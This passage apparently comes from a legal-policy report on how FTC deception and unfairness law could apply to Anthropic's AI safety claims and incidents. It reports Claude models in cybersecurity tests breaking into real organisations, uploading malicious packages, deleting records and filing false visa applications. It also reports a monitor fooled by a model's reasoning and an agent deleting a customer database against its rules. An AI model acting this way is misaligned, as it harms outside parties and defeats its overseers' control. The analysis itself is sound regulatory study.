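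The FTC has acted on statements to officials before. In 2003 it accused the oil company Unocal of misleading California regulators about its patents while they were writing standards for petrol, and the commissioners held that the right to petition does not protect every deliberate misrepresentation to a regulator. Unocal settled in 2005. But the case was about competition, and the commissioners distinguished technical proceedings from political ones such as a Senate hearing. The FTC would have a better chance if Anthropic put a clip of the testimony on a product page, because the company would then be using Amodei's words to sell Claude.

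This protection also makes it hard to build a case on Ferguson's complaint about a regulatory moat, because executives who exaggerate the danger to win new laws are lobbying. An investigation meant to punish them for it would itself raise First Amendment problems. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic has warned investors about "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety.

### A pitch to investors

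A chief executive's pitch to investors promotes the company's shares rather than its products. Amodei might tell fund managers that Claude's safety record helps Anthropic win business. FTC lawyers could argue that newspapers repeat such remarks to the public and that investors and customers are often the same people. The S-1 supports the second point by describing the holders of one class of Anthropic's stock as "primarily strategic business partners". A partner that also buys Claude could rely on the same safety claim as both an investor and a customer. Anthropic would answer that the audience is deciding whether to buy shares, and that Congress made the SEC responsible for regulating what companies tell investors. This is probably the stronger position unless Anthropic also used the remarks to sell Claude.

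Securities law has its own tests, including whether a statement would matter to a reasonable investor, who may care about a safety failure only because of its effect on the share price. The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the law but does not check that a prospectus is true, and Anthropic must state on the cover of its S-1 that the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Investors themselves can also sue, which consumers cannot do under Section 5. If an S-1 contains an important false statement when it takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The chief executive must sign the document and can also be liable, unless he shows that he investigated reasonably and believed it was true.

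Opinions also receive some protection here. According to the legal archive Oyez, the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if it later proves wrong. Justice Kagan added that an opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. If Anthropic wrote that it believed its safeguards were adequate, investors could reasonably assume that someone had examined them.

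The government also controls much of what a company tells investors and when. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft S-1 in June in a notice under Rule 135, which limits such notices to basic facts about the planned offering. *Assessing Commercial Disclosure Requirements under the First Amendment* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) gives securities registrations as an example of disclosures that the government can require even though they compel speech. Anthropic included many of the warnings in the S-1 because of such requirements, so they are poor evidence of what it would choose to tell customers.

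The two bodies of law can overlap. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds, partly over a security statement on its website that was mainly for customers. The following year a judge allowed that claim to proceed but dismissed claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he found those statements too vague. The agency dropped the case in 2025. FTC lawyers could likewise compare the S-1 with Anthropic's other statements. Mowshowitz thought that in the filing Anthropic had played down its willingness "to pay real costs for safety", while Amodei later wrote that the company had often given up revenue for its mission. The two messages may differ only in emphasis, but FTC lawyers could ask Anthropic's executives to reconcile them.

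### Predicting danger and claiming to be safer

Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is an opinion about a whole technology, and he doesn't offer Claude as protection against it. A statement such as "Claude is less likely than other chatbots to help with an attack" is a claim about a product, which Anthropic could test before publishing and which might lead a customer to choose Claude. If he said both in one interview, a court could protect the estimate and still let the FTC act on the product claim.

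Many statements fall between the two. Amodei has written that the right choices by developers can make the risks of AI "very small". Taken literally, this is a general opinion, but some readers will conclude that Anthropic makes the right choices and that Claude is safe. That would be an implied claim, and FTC lawyers would probably need a consumer survey to prove that people understood the statement that way. A warning can also imply that a model is powerful, for example by saying that it might help someone break into a bank. This implication would help the FTC only if the model were much weaker than consumers understood Amodei to say.

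Frank warnings mostly help Anthropic in a deception case, because the net impression of a product changes when its maker repeatedly warns about what could go wrong. Nolan reported that Anthropic's S-1 acknowledges concern about existential risk "within our organization". But a general warning does not correct a specific false claim. If Anthropic falsely told a hospital that it monitored every Claude agent, Amodei's essays on human extinction would not be a defence.

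### When an executive is personally liable

Kasky's suit named five Nike officers, and the FTC can also name individuals. If it proves that the company violated Section 5, it can obtain an order against an executive who took part directly in the deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. To also get money from the executive, it must show that he knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or strongly suspected the deception and avoided finding out. It does not have to prove that he intended to cheat anyone.

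A senior title is evidence of authority, but courts also look at what the person did. In the POM pomegranate juice case, the appeals court upheld an order against the company's president, Matthew Tupper, who had taken part in its advertising although the owners had the final say. The FTC has also held an executive responsible for poor safeguards. Its 2023 order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly followed a data breach and binds the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, personally. If he takes a senior post at another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he may have to set up a security programme there.

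If a court found one of Amodei's own statements deceptive, his direct participation would be easy to prove. If the false claim were on a sales page he had never seen, FTC lawyers would rely on his authority. He is chief executive and a director, and after the share offering he and his six co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The trust limits his control of the company because it can choose most of the directors, but he could almost certainly still have a web page corrected.

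Knowledge would be harder to prove. A chief executive who repeats what his safety staff told him, with no reason to doubt it, has not knowingly deceived anyone, even if the staff were wrong. His position would be much worse if they had warned him that the claim was false and he kept making it. Amodei's frequent remarks about the limits of safety tests suggest that he is candid, but they would also make it hard for him to say he didn't know that a favourable result might be unreliable.

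The October demands for testimony do not show that FTC staff are considering any of this. An executive who receives one may be the person who knows how the company tests its models, and the FTC would have to name him in a complaint before it could hold him liable. No known report, including Curi's, names Amodei as a recipient. The closest is a brief from a Chinese news site, DoNews' *FTC加码调查头部AI企业，拟强制传唤高管取证* (2026), which says that the FTC planned to call chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Amodei. DoNews published it on 30 September, almost four weeks before the FTC sent the demands, with a notice that an AI model had written it.

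## Incidents and records that can be set against the claims

Anthropic published most of the evidence that outsiders can compare with its safety claims. In the second half of 2026 it reported that its models had broken into other organisations' computers, and it gave METR enough access to criticise one of its Risk Reports in detail. Outsiders therefore know mainly what the company looked for and chose to disclose. FTC staff reading its files might find worse incidents, or find that the public ones were less serious than they sound.

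### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. By 24 July it had found three cases among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

In each case Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the connection was open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular, and the models attacked real organisations:

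- Claude Opus 4.7 went after a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
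- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and tried to notify all three organisations, but could not reach one. The other two had not noticed anything. The oldest of these runs dated from April, so Anthropic had taken about three months to find it.

Anthropic took even longer to find a fourth break-in. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it realised that its first search had missed some tests with internet access. In one of these, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September in an assessment of the incidents. By then it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts from other tests and from training, and it reported "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

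The September assessment also changed the explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic had described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models apparently mistook the real internet for part of the exercise. Its researchers then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed".

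In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from the fact that the research model had stopped its attack on its own, but the model continued in most of the reruns reported by September. Anthropic also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the company had not mentioned in July.

The most important claim for customers in the July post was that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". The models had run without those safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability. In September Anthropic reported that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents disclosed in July, and that a new set of live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour. But it also reported that the filters that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped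 only two of the three. Another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, although its system cards had described milder forms. When it rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures are relevant to the system cards and to the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic rated the expected harm from known misalignment as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company had rated misalignment risk "very low" in its previous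 report.

Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another, hidden their actions or pursued their own goals. But its original explanation does not cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August. Mythos 5 had again taken unauthorised actions online, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

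The company did change its practice, stopping all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that some high-risk training environments were still on hold at the end of August. TechSpot quoted the company's admissions that the incidents were a "failure of operational security" and that its models are not "perfectly aligned". In September, the company signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

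### Visa applications and a false police tip

In late September, Anthropic discovered that its models had also been using government websites. On 8 October it told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official for this, who said staff had processed none of the applications and nobody had hacked the department's systems. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

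On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House body that Ferguson co-chairs, condemned the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They told all AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional", but named no penalty for failing to report. Late that day Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents but did not identify the systems. It had told the officials that the activity was over. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the company described the events as "unintended".

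The two descriptions are compatible. A visa application from a model that won't travel is false regardless of who intended to send it, but the task force did not allege that anyone at Anthropic had told a model to apply. Officials used the word "fraudulent" in a press statement, and no court has considered whether it applies.

This episode bears most directly on Anthropic's statement of 9 September that a very wide search had found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. All 20 visa applications predated that statement. The search may have missed them, or staff may have rated an unprocessed web form as less serious than a break-in, which would be a defensible judgement. Anthropic also took roughly one to two weeks to tell the government, compared with three days to contact the organisations in July. During that time the White House held its signing ceremony for the self-policing pledge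 and the FTC investigation became public. The company may have needed the time to establish what had happened.

### Cathedral's way into the business systems

On 26 October, Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the security start-up Cathedral had used its own AI agents to find routes into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral. Its researchers were working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme and got in through weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales.

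*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, gives a fuller account. Cathedral's researchers saw meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced models. They also reached business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day and informed federal officials. The coverage does not date the intrusion, so it's unclear how long Anthropic knew before the public did.

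Cathedral called its findings a wake-up call for American business. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications, breaking the rules of the bounty programme and not fully disclosing what it had done. It also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, who heads information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft findings at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, although many companies struggle with this.

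Anthropic's main public security promises are about the theft of its models, and Cathedral did not get near the models. The intrusion also doesn't contradict Anthropic's privacy promises about chats, because the researchers never reached the chats. It would matter more if Anthropic had told business customers that it vetted its suppliers or protected account records to a particular standard. Companies often make such claims in contracts and in the security questionnaires that large customers send them, but few of these documents are public.

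### A gap in the filters, and misuse by customers

Anthropic disclosed another failure in its August Risk Report. As ai.rud.is pointed out, the company had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, which it hadn't noticed at the time. As a result, it retrospectively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to maintain or improve its protections against these same weapons. It first activated the stricter protections in May 2025, so if the gap came after that, it lasted for most of the time they had been in force. The gap does not show that anybody got dangerous help through it.

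Safeguards can also work as designed and still let people cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Criminals used Claude for a network of fake dating apps, and other users built surveillance systems to identify dissidents. The company says these are its most notable cases, not typical ones, so readers can't infer from them how often the safeguards fail.

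### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in that version just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that telling readers the figure was roughly two would have been more informative than telling them only that it was below two.

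METR (2026) had already found in May that the equivalent section of the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

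METR published that review on 5 November alongside a broader study of Anthropic's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR employees worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not try out the unreleased models themselves. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

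Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR gave that figure a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

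The November estimate does not by itself disprove what Anthropic wrote in August. METR measured how fast the models were improving in October, from all causes, while Anthropic had described how much AI was speeding up its research some months earlier. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level, which is still short of the doubling that Anthropic said had "not yet" happened. The private version of the August report is stronger evidence, because it shows that Anthropic had doubts about the claim at the time and left them out of the public version.

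Readers cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check and said he agreed with many of its conclusions.

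Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review, taking the view that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In an amended S-1 on 10 November, the company stated that it had met the threshold, but said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

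### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that he had warned of human extinction and had said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk.

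Coxon's statement is testimony, whereas METR's estimate comes with data, a method and a range of error, and another team with the same access could repeat the work. People who agree on every fact may still disagree with Coxon's judgement that a company is irresponsible. But he may know things that no benchmark measures, such as whether managers overruled a safety team or hurried a test. FTC lawyers could ask him under oath what he saw, when, and who else was there, and then look for messages that confirm or contradict him. One researcher sees only part of a company, though, and colleagues who stayed might describe the same meetings differently.

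His warning is relevant to Amodei's statement that Anthropic had tried to put caution before speed, but it can't by itself disprove a claim about effort. His public criticism is consistent with Anthropic's promise not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

### Comparing the claims with the records

The table shows, for each pair, a provisional judgement of whether the record contradicts the claim, qualifies it or does not affect it. These judgements are based on public information, so the table also lists the internal records that would most help to settle each question.

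| Claim | Public record | Effect on the claim | Internal records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The break-ins were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (30 July) | Anthropic's September assessment | Contradicts it | Researchers' notes and messages from before 30 July |
| Safeguards on generally available models "would have blocked" the behaviour (30 July) | Anthropic's tests of its filters | Qualifies it | Tests run before 30 July, and a list of the safeguards in each product on that date |
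| A wide search found nothing else as serious (9 September) | Visa applications from May and August | Qualifies it | The scope of the search and the severity ratings |
| AI has not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2" (August) | The private version of the report, and METR's review | Qualifies it | Drafts of the public version, with reviewers' comments |
| Anthropic will maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons (July) | The eleven-month gap in the filters | May contradict it, depending on the dates | Logs showing when the gap began and ended and what the filters missed |
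| Expected harm from known misalignment "is low" (August) | The break-ins, and the later simulations | Qualifies it | What the report's authors knew about the January incident |
| Anthropic keeps chats only for stated periods (August 2025) | The Cathedral intrusion | Leaves it untouched | Deletion and access logs |
| Anthropic tried to put caution before speed (September) | Coxon's resignation, and the pauses in training | Leaves it untouched | Launch schedules and objections from safety staff |

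Only the first claim in the table clearly conflicts with a later record, and Anthropic withdrew that claim within six weeks. The claim about safeguards is more useful to the FTC because it describes products that people were using. Anthropic published it only six days after identifying the incidents. If engineers used those days to run the filters on the transcripts, the company had evidence for the claim, and the mixed results in September show only that it was too broad. If the company just assumed the filters would work, it lacked the evidence it needed at publication, and the favourable results came too late to provide it.

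Claims about outside review also need care. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR, though it did not do so or remove anything. They based the review only on the company's internal report, and a customer who hears that METR reviewed Anthropic's work would probably imagine a deeper inspection. In September, Infosecurity Magazine relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that the company's trust had not used its power to request an external review. None of this contradicts Amodei's promise of employee-like access for evaluators, which applied to future work by groups that the company would choose. The contracts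 would show what the promise covers.

### How far disclosure helps Anthropic

A failed test makes an advertisement false only if it disproves something the company advertised. Carmakers, for example, crash cars in laboratories to find out how they fail. Anthropic's models failed in exercises in which the company had told them to attack and had removed the usual safeguards, so the results are little evidence of how Claude treats a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet. The comparison with carmakers has limits, because their tests don't normally damage other people's property.

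Anthropic had also warned people beforehand. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that, in some tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anyone who read that would not have thought the models perfectly safe. Anthropic could not have mentioned the January break-in then because it didn't know about it, although the evidence was already in its files. This supports the company's honesty but counts against any claim that it monitored its tests closely.

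Disclosure can also be a form of promotion. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta joked that Anthropic seemed to be boasting about outdoing OpenAI. Anthropic did compare itself with OpenAI several times in the July post. It pointed out that it had found the incidents through its own review, and that its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. Both points appear to be accurate. But in the same list, Anthropic included its view that the incidents were mainly an operational failure, a view it later withdrew.

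Anthropic published its revised account in a long technical assessment, so customers who did not read it may have missed the correction. Anthropic's sales presentations from August and September would show whether staff kept using the July account to reassure customers after researchers had begun to doubt it.

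## How the unfairness test applies to an AI developer's safeguards

Section 5 forbids unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, so FTC lawyers could challenge an AI developer's weak safeguards even if the company had described them accurately.

The FTC (1984) decided that the tractor maker International Harvester had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers properly about a fire hazard, although its silence had not deceived anyone. If the fuel cap came off one of its petrol tractors while the engine was hot, fuel could shoot out and ignite. The agency alleged that the company had known or should have known about the hazard since 1955. The D.C. Circuit (1985) later upheld an FTC rule against certain harsh terms in loan contracts. It rejected lenders' argument that the agency could act only if a seller had deceived or coerced its customers or withheld important information.

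Anthropic's candour about its failures would therefore not be a complete defence against a charge of unfairness, though it helps against a charge of deception. However, the FTC would have to prove injury, which a deception charge does not require.

### The three conditions

Congress wrote the test into the FTC Act in 1994, in 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC can declare a practice unfair only if all three of these conditions hold:

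1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Congress took the conditions from a letter that the FTC had sent to two senators in 1980. In it, the agency said that substantial injury usually means lost money or a danger to health or safety, and that trivial or speculative harm is not enough. A small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. The FTC doesn't expect consumers to go to the expense of hiring experts to test everything they buy, even though they could in theory avoid injuries that way.

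The FTC may consider established public policies along with the other evidence, but it cannot base its decision primarily on them. Congress had reason to set this limit. In a 2003 history of the unfairness power, the FTC admitted that it had misused that power in the 1970s "to legislate against perceived violations of 'public policy'". Its staff had proposed banning television advertisements aimed at young children, and Congress, annoyed by the proposal, let the agency's funding lapse briefly in 1980. In a case against an AI developer, FTC lawyers could cite the laws against computer hacking as evidence that break-ins are harmful, but they could not rely mainly on Ferguson's view that companies should not release unsafe AI.

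### Wyndham and poor data security

The FTC's data-security cases are the closest precedents because they involve companies whose weak safeguards let someone else do the damage. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's network three times and stole customers' card details. The alleged fraud losses were at least $10.6 million, according to the National Law Review's *Third Circuit Says FTC Can Regulate Corporate Cybersecurity Policies*. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls. It also sued over Wyndham's privacy policy, but the appeal was about unfairness.

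Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case. It argued that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity and that, even if it did, a company was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security measures the law required, as Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham* (2015) explains. The Third Circuit rejected both arguments. According to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority*, it held that the statute itself gave companies fair notice that they must weigh the probability and expected size of harm that consumers cannot avoid against the cost to consumers of stronger security. The judges thought it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham after the second attack that a court might find its security inadequate. Wyndham also pointed out that criminals had done the harm, but the court answered that a company can still be liable for harm it could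 have foreseen.

The ruling did not establish that Wyndham had broken the law. Perkins Coie's *Third Circuit Affirms FTC Authority to Police Whether Companies* notes that the company could still have won later in the case. Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether its security was unfair.

Under *Wyndham*, the FTC could sue an AI developer without first publishing a standard for testing AI agents. The developer would have a better argument about notice than Wyndham did, because network engineers already understood firewalls in 2008, while there is no comparably settled method for containing an AI agent. But the court also noted that Wyndham had allegedly left out some protections altogether, which is worse than having weak ones, according to JD Supra's *Litigation Alert*. A developer that never checked whether its test machines could reach the internet would be in a similar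 position to Wyndham. The comparison would be much weaker if the agent had escaped through a flaw that no expert knew about.

### LabMD and an order that was too vague

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. In 2005 its billing manager installed file-sharing software that exposed a file on 9,300 people that included their social security numbers and medical information, according to the National Law Review's *Vague FTC Order Addressing Data Security Struck Down*. A security firm found the file, but the FTC had no proof that anyone had used it to harm a patient, so the agency's own judge dismissed the case. The commissioners overruled him, reasoning that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if it is unlikely, as Paul Hastings' *11th Circuit to FTC* reports. They ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

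In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair and looked only at the remedy. The order required LabMD to replace its whole security programme with one that met "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", in the words of Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), but did not prohibit any specific practice. The court complained that the FTC had said "precious little about how this is to be accomplished", according to Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018). A company that disobeys an order faces penalties, so it needs to know what the order forbids. The judges reasoned that if an FTC expert testified that LabMD should have adopted some measure, and LabMD's expert testified that it was unnecessary, a court could not fairly punish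 the company for agreeing with its own expert.

An order to make Claude "reasonably safe" would have the same defect, probably to a greater degree, because experts disagree even about how to measure a model's safety. The FTC would do better to forbid Anthropic from running hacking exercises on any machine that can reach the internet unless staff have tested the network block that day. A judge could tell from the logs whether the company had obeyed. But such an order deals with the last accident, and a model might cause the next one in some other way.

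*LabMD* does not bind courts in California, but Anthropic might still be able to use it. If the FTC issued an administrative order, the company could appeal in any circuit where it does business or used the practice, according to the text of the FTC Act on govinfo. Having customers in Georgia or Florida could therefore let Anthropic appeal to the Eleventh Circuit. If the FTC sued in a federal court in San Francisco, the appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit.

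The Eleventh Circuit also wrote that an unfair practice must meet the three conditions and offend some established legal standard, such as the law of negligence. A federal judge in Idaho declined to follow that reading in 2023.

### An AI agent that breaks into an outside system

Suppose a developer tells an agent to attack a practice computer, but somebody has left the internet connection open and the agent breaks into a real organisation, as Claude models did in 2026. It probably doesn't matter whether the organisation had bought anything from the developer, because the statute requires injury to "consumers", who need not be the company's own customers. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld an unfairness ruling against Neovi, whose software let people print cheques without proving that they owned the bank account. Fraudsters used it to take money from strangers who had never dealt with Neovi.

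Courts have also accepted that small businesses can be consumers. A software company with its own security team would be a harder case, and FTC lawyers might prefer to focus on any private individuals whose details were in the company's database. Having victims abroad would not defeat the case, because the FTC Act, as published on govinfo, covers practices that involve important conduct in the United States and allows restitution to foreign victims.

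**Injury.** An organisation whose systems are broken into has to investigate, replace its passwords and perhaps restore deleted records. If that costs one company a few thousand dollars, a court might not call the injury substantial. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded ran on 15 systems, so the costs of that incident could add up, although Anthropic has not published a figure.

FTC lawyers would find it harder to rely on harm that might have happened. In 2017 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed an unfairness claim about security flaws in D-Link's routers and cameras because the FTC had not identified anyone the flaws had actually hurt. He suggested that the agency might have done better by arguing that customers had paid for devices that were less secure than D-Link advertised. The Eleventh Circuit, when it suspended the FTC's order against LabMD during the appeal in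 2016, also doubted that "likely" harm could include harm with a low likelihood.

In International Harvester, the FTC found substantial injury even though it knew of only 12 serious injuries among about 1.3 million tractors. One person had died and others had suffered severe burns. Anthropic's models did get into other people's systems, so the FTC would have more evidence than it had against D-Link. A claim that similar agents might cause a catastrophe would be much more speculative.

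**Avoidability.** The organisations had no warning that an AI model was about to attack them, and two of the three in Anthropic's July report had not noticed anything. Anthropic could answthat businesses should use strong passwords and fix known flaws anyway, because criminals also attack them. That argument has some force for a large company, which the FTC expects to protect its customers' data. But it does not apply to the people named in the database, who could do nothing about the test or the company's passwords.

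A paying customer may be able to prevent the harm. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small maker of car-rental software, in about nine seconds. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the agent broke PocketOS's written safety rules and used a credential it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS could have kept that credential out of the agent's reach, so Anthropic could argue that the customer might reasonably have avoided the loss. That argument would be weaker if PocketOS did not know, and had no good way to find out, that an agent might search for credentials.

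The size of the benefits depends largely on how the FTC describes the practice. Hacking tests in general have large benefits because they let a developer discover what a model can do before criminals get hold of it, and removing the model's usual safeguards may be necessary to learn this. But if the practice is running such tests without checking the internet connection, the benefit is only the time and money saved by skipping the check. FTC lawyers would naturally choose the narrower description. Anthropic would reply that the lawyers were judging with hindsight, since a developer has to guard against hundreds of possible mistakes, and checking for all of them could slow safety research considerably.

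Effects on competition also count. Anthropic could find expensive testing requirements easier to meet than a start-up would, a concern close to Ferguson's own complaint about a regulatory moat. Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer-protection director, has said that a responsible agency must consider whether its action would produce real benefits compared with not acting.

### A worked example with invented numbers

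All the figures in this example are invented. A developer runs 100,000 hacking exercises a year without checking that each machine is cut off from the internet. An automatic check would cost $300,000 a year and prevent nine out of ten break-ins. The average break-in costs outsiders $200,000. The harm that the check would prevent in a year is:

number of runs × chance of a break-in per run × cost of a break-in × share prevented

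If one run in 20,000 leads to a break-in, the developer can expect five a year. They would do $1 million of damage, of which the check would prevent $900,000. That is three times its cost, so the savings from leaving it out do not outweigh the injury. The answer changes if break-ins are rarer:

| Chance of a break-in per run | Expected break-ins a year | Harm the check prevents | Cost of the check | Is it worth the cost? |
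|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | $900,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 60,000 | 1.7 | $300,000 | $300,000 | It breaks even |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | $90,000 | $300,000 | No |

Before anything has gone wrong, the developer probably doesn't know which row applies. Suppose its engineers see a 10% chance that the rate is 1 in 20,000 and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 200,000. The expected saving is then 10% of $900,000 plus 90% of $90,000, or $171,000, and skipping the check looks defensible. If they thought the two rates equally likely, the expected saving would be $495,000 and they should pay for the check. The check becomes worth paying for when they put the chance of the higher rate at about 26%.

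An incident can push them past that point. One break-in in the first 10,000 runs is about six times as likely under the higher rate, so if it happens, the engineers should raise their estimate of the chance that the higher rate is correct from 10% to about 41%. The expected saving then rises to roughly $426,000 a year, and skipping the check, which was defensible before the break-in, becomes hard to defend. The Third Circuit made much the same point about Wyndham's second hack, though it did not do this calculation.

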